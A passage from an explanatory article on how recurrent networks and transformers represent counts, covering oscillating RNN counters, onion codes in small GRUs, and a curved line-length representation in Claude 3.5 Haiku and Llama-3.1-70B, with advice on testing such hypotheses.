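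Wiles and Elman expected at least one unit to rise steadily with the number of a's. They plotted the two units, found that both oscillated, and rejected the hypothesis. While the network read a's, the first unit swung above and below a fixed value, and each swing was smaller than the last. At the first b, the second unit took over, with swings that grew. Once these swings were large enough, the network predicted the start of a new string. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

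A single number can imitate the mechanism if it starts at 1 and is multiplied by −0.8 at each a and by −1.25 at each b. On "aaabbb" it takes the values −0.8, 0.64, −0.512, 0.64, −0.8 and 1. It returns to 1 exactly when the letters balance. Over a run of 11 a's, a linear fit between the count and this number has an R² of only 0.03. But the logarithm of its absolute value falls by the same amount at every a, so a search that included this logarithm would find a perfect fit.

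The solution was fragile, and the networks that had generalised no longer did so after another million training inputs. But small manual adjustments to the weights extended the range to n = 85, so the mechanism can count much further than it did after training alone.

### Onion codes

Nearly thirty years later, networks trained on a different task also learned a code based on scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained GRUs with 48 to 1,024 units to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them in order. While repeating them, each network received its previous output as input. It had to store every symbol together with its position.

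The first hypothesis was that the final state has a separate subspace for each position, meaning a group of directions that holds only the symbol at that position. The researchers tested this with a form of distributed alignment search that also learned how many directions to assign to each position. If the network has read "XdYc", replacing its subspaces for positions 1 and 3 with those from "bkam" should make it write "bdac". This worked in the two largest network sizes and almost never in the three smallest.

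The second hypothesis was that the subspaces hold pairs of neighbouring symbols. A network that receives its own output could use these pairs by looking up the one that begins with the symbol it has just written, then writing the second symbol. This can't be the whole mechanism, since a symbol may occur twice in a sequence. Exchanging pairs worked well in networks with 256 or more units and about half the time in those with 128, but still failed at the two smallest sizes.

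To check whether the method was too weak for small networks, the researchers trained control GRUs that did not receive their own output while writing. Exchanging pairs worked 95 percent of the time in those with 64 units, so the failure in the original 64-unit networks reflects how they store the sequence. The check is less useful for 48 units, where the control networks did not learn the task well and the exchange worked only 18 percent of the time.

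The gates suggested a third hypothesis. In a GRU with 1,024 units, each unit's update gate closed sharply at a certain position and froze its value. With 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, so the network wrote each new symbol at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion code, because the network has to peel off the outer layer to reach the next.

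An onion code can represent a whole string as one number. If a is +1, b is −1, and the scale is multiplied by 0.4 after each letter, the string "abb" becomes 1 − 0.4 − 0.16 = 0.44.

| Number | Sign | Letter written | What the network removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | + | a | 1 |
| −0.56 | − | b | −0.4 |
| −0.16 | − | b | −0.16 |
| 0 | | | |

The sign always gives the next letter, because all the later letters together contribute at most 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + ..., which is less than 0.67. Any factor below 0.5 has this property. But no straight-line formula can recover the second letter directly. The strings "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" give 1.4, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.4, so the second letter alternates between a and b as the value falls. The researchers built a larger network on the same principle, with a factor of 0.4, and it learned the task perfectly in all five runs.

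To test the onion hypothesis on the trained GRUs, they learned one vector per symbol and a scale for each position j:

```
scale(j) = g γ^j + β j + b
new state = old state + scale(j) × (vector of new symbol − vector of old symbol)
```

The numbers g, γ, β and b may differ between units, and the multiplication is unit by unit. If the code is right, the network should then repeat the sequence with the new symbol at position j and everything else unchanged. The table gives the share of successes for each hypothesis, averaged over five runs:

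| Units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the sequence correctly | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Separate subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Separate subspace for each pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion code | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

With γ and β fixed at 1, so that the scale could not vary properly with position, the success rate was only 21 percent.

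The onion edit also works on the large networks, which do have separate subspaces. It succeeded 98 percent of the time on 1,024-unit networks that did not receive their own output, although these networks cannot peel an onion code. The researchers suggest that the formula can imitate any set of gates that close one after another. A score of 0.87 would therefore be weak evidence for an onion code if the other hypotheses had not failed on the same networks.

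Decoding the stored sequence provides separate evidence. A linear formula recovered the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-unit GRUs only 1 percent of the time, while a decoder that removed one symbol at a time succeeded 97 percent of the time. The linear formula recovered 89 percent of the sequences in networks of the same size that did not receive their own output as input.

The small networks probably use this code because they lack room for separate subspaces. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 48 or 64 dimensions can hold at right angles. An onion code needs only 30 distinguishable directions, but the network can retrieve the symbols only in sequence, and rounding limits how many layers fit. Csordás and colleagues found the code only in small GRUs on this one task, and they don't know whether larger models use anything similar.

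### Line length on a curved path

In work first published in October 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied a modern counterpart of the 2015 line-length problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model has to work out how many characters the current line contains, but it reads tokens, and its input doesn't include their lengths.

A linear formula fitted to the model's internal state after an early layer predicts this count with an R² of 0.985. Despite this close fit, the average states for the counts from 1 to 150 form the curve mentioned earlier instead of lying along a single direction. The curve twists so much that capturing 95 percent of the variation takes six dimensions.

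A simple curve shows how both results can hold. Suppose three numbers in the state are cos(2πn/50), sin(2πn/50) and n/100, so that the state follows a spiral as the count n goes from 0 to 100. The third number alone predicts n with an R² of 1, yet it accounts for only 8 percent of the total variation in the three numbers. If a researcher changes only this number to move the count from 0 to 25, the state leaves the spiral, because the first number should also have changed from 1 to −1.

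Ten of the model's features also track the count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and two or three are active at a time. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model distinguishes long counts less finely than short ones. Even the best reading of the count, from a set of 150 classifiers, one for each count, had a typical error of five characters.

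The researchers then tested whether the model uses these six dimensions. Removing them from one early layer raised the prediction error substantially only where the next token was a line break. In another test, the current line had 42 characters, the limit was 50, and the next word needed ten. Replacing the average state for 42 with the average for other counts changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers changed only the six dimensions.

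Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why a single direction would be a poor way for this model to represent the count. The first is that large counts would be hard to tell apart. A transformer repeatedly rescales its internal vectors to a standard length, which brings large values closer together. Suppose each character adds 0.1 along one direction and the rest of the vector has length 1. The vectors for 1 and 2 characters then differ by an angle of 5.6 degrees, but those for 149 and 150 differ by only 0.03 degrees. If the counts lie along a curve instead, neighbouring counts can stay well apart without any vector growing long.

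The other reason is that the count has to be compared with the line width. Some attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, in effect rotate the curve for the current count. Each count then lines up with a slightly larger line width, so these heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this at different distances from the limit, and their combined output gives the number of characters left. If the count and the line width were stored as numbers along a single direction, the heads could only multiply them, and the product doesn't peak when the line is about to end.

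The 2015 cell and this curve have the same job. Both follow the distance from the last line break, start again at each break, and arose from training on text without any instruction to count. Otherwise they differ considerably:

| | Cell of Karpathy and colleagues | Curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Where the count is | one number | a path in about six dimensions |
| How it arises | the old value carried forward and changed at each character | attention heads estimate it again at every token |
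| Line widths examined | about 70 characters | 15 to 150 characters |
| Reported accuracy of the count | none | typical error of five characters |
| Evidence that the network uses it | none from interventions | removal and replacement change the line breaks |

The heads in the first layer roughly estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last break and the average token length, about four characters. They correct the estimate if the tokens are longer or shorter than usual, and the second layer refines the result. Five heads in the first layer reach an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

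This explanation led the researchers to inputs that break the count. Some of the heads also respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. Inserting it into ordinary prose disrupted the prediction of the line break, although the line length stayed the same. Of the 180 two-character strings they tried, most had a moderate effect, and the few that had a large effect were mostly related to code. A hypothesis that the count restarts only at line breaks would fail on such text.

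*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, July 2026) found a similar curve in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words, and for up to ten words the length was almost always exact. The combined response of three attention heads in one layer grew stronger as the end of the sentence approached.

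The same heads matter when the model has to infer the length. The researchers gave it two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third. When they replaced the internal state at the end of the first two strings with the state from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Target lengths and current positions lie on two curves, and each position lines up best with the matching length, much as in Claude.

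The curve therefore appears in more than one model and for more than line breaks. Dunefsky and colleagues also found the heads' signal near the end of embedded tweets, table cells and code strings of fixed length. The evidence for those uses is weaker because the examples were selected for a strong signal and there were no interventions.

### Whether a distributed count is a counter

The definition used so far requires a counter to be a single cell, so none of these codes qualifies. But its equation also applies to a weighted sum of cells. If w · c_t rises by k at every event and otherwise stays the same, the network counts along the direction w, and the same hypothesis function, error limit and tests apply. It seems reasonable to call this a counter, as long as the claim is about the direction instead of a cell.

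The other codes fit less well:

| Code | What changes by a fixed amount at each event |
|---|---|
| Single cell | the cell's value |
| Direction | one weighted sum of the cells |
| Oscillation with changing size | the logarithm of the size |
| Onion code | roughly, the logarithm of the scale at which the next symbol enters |
| Curved path | at best the distance along the curve, with less resolution at high counts |

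Wiles and Elman write that their network's mechanism has "some but not all the properties of a counter". They saw no way to read the exact count from the state at every moment, although during the b's one could tell how many were left. Rodríguez later used the word more freely, describing similar plain networks as counting up and down and citing a 1999 paper he wrote with Wiles and Elman.

How a mechanism should behave on longer inputs matters more than whether we call it a counter. A counter along a direction should keep working until its range runs out. An oscillation that shrinks by a fifth at each step will soon be too small to read. If the model learned a curve for 1 to 150 characters, we can't clearly predict what it will do at 300. Anyone who calls all of these "counters" has to state how each should fail.

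### More freedom, stricter tests

A search over directions can find counts that the network never uses. Suppose an LSTM has one cell that counts a's and another that counts b's. Their sum is the number of items read, or position, and their difference is the number of a's minus the number of b's. A linear search will recover all four quantities with an R² of 1, even if no part of the network combines the two cells. A search over single cells would find only the two counts that have their own cells.

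Curved and scale-based codes give the researcher still more freedom, because the researcher also chooses the shape of the formula. Sutter and colleagues repeatedly tried to align a network with an algorithm as it trained. With a flexible non-linear map, the exchanges were almost perfect from the beginning, before the network could do the task well. A linear map's results stayed closer to the network's own accuracy. However, the researchers could not formally justify favouring the linear account on this basis, and even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the network.

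Researchers should therefore test a direction or curve more strictly than a single cell. After fitting it, they should apply it unchanged to longer inputs and to a different mix of symbols. For instance, a formula that combines a's and b's to imitate position on one mix may fail on another. The rival hypotheses and the untrained copy from the earlier tests are still useful controls, as is a copy from early in training, if they saved one.

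Interventions also need more care. The researcher can shift the state along a direction much as they would shift a single cell, but if the count follows a curve, they have to move the state along that curve from one average state to another. In both cases, an equal shift in a random direction serves as a control.

It also makes sense to test single cells before looking for a direction across many cells. With a single cell, the researcher chooses from perhaps 1,000 candidates, and anyone can check the result by reading one number. A direction across the same 1,000 cells has 1,000 adjustable weights, so an equally good fit is weaker evidence.
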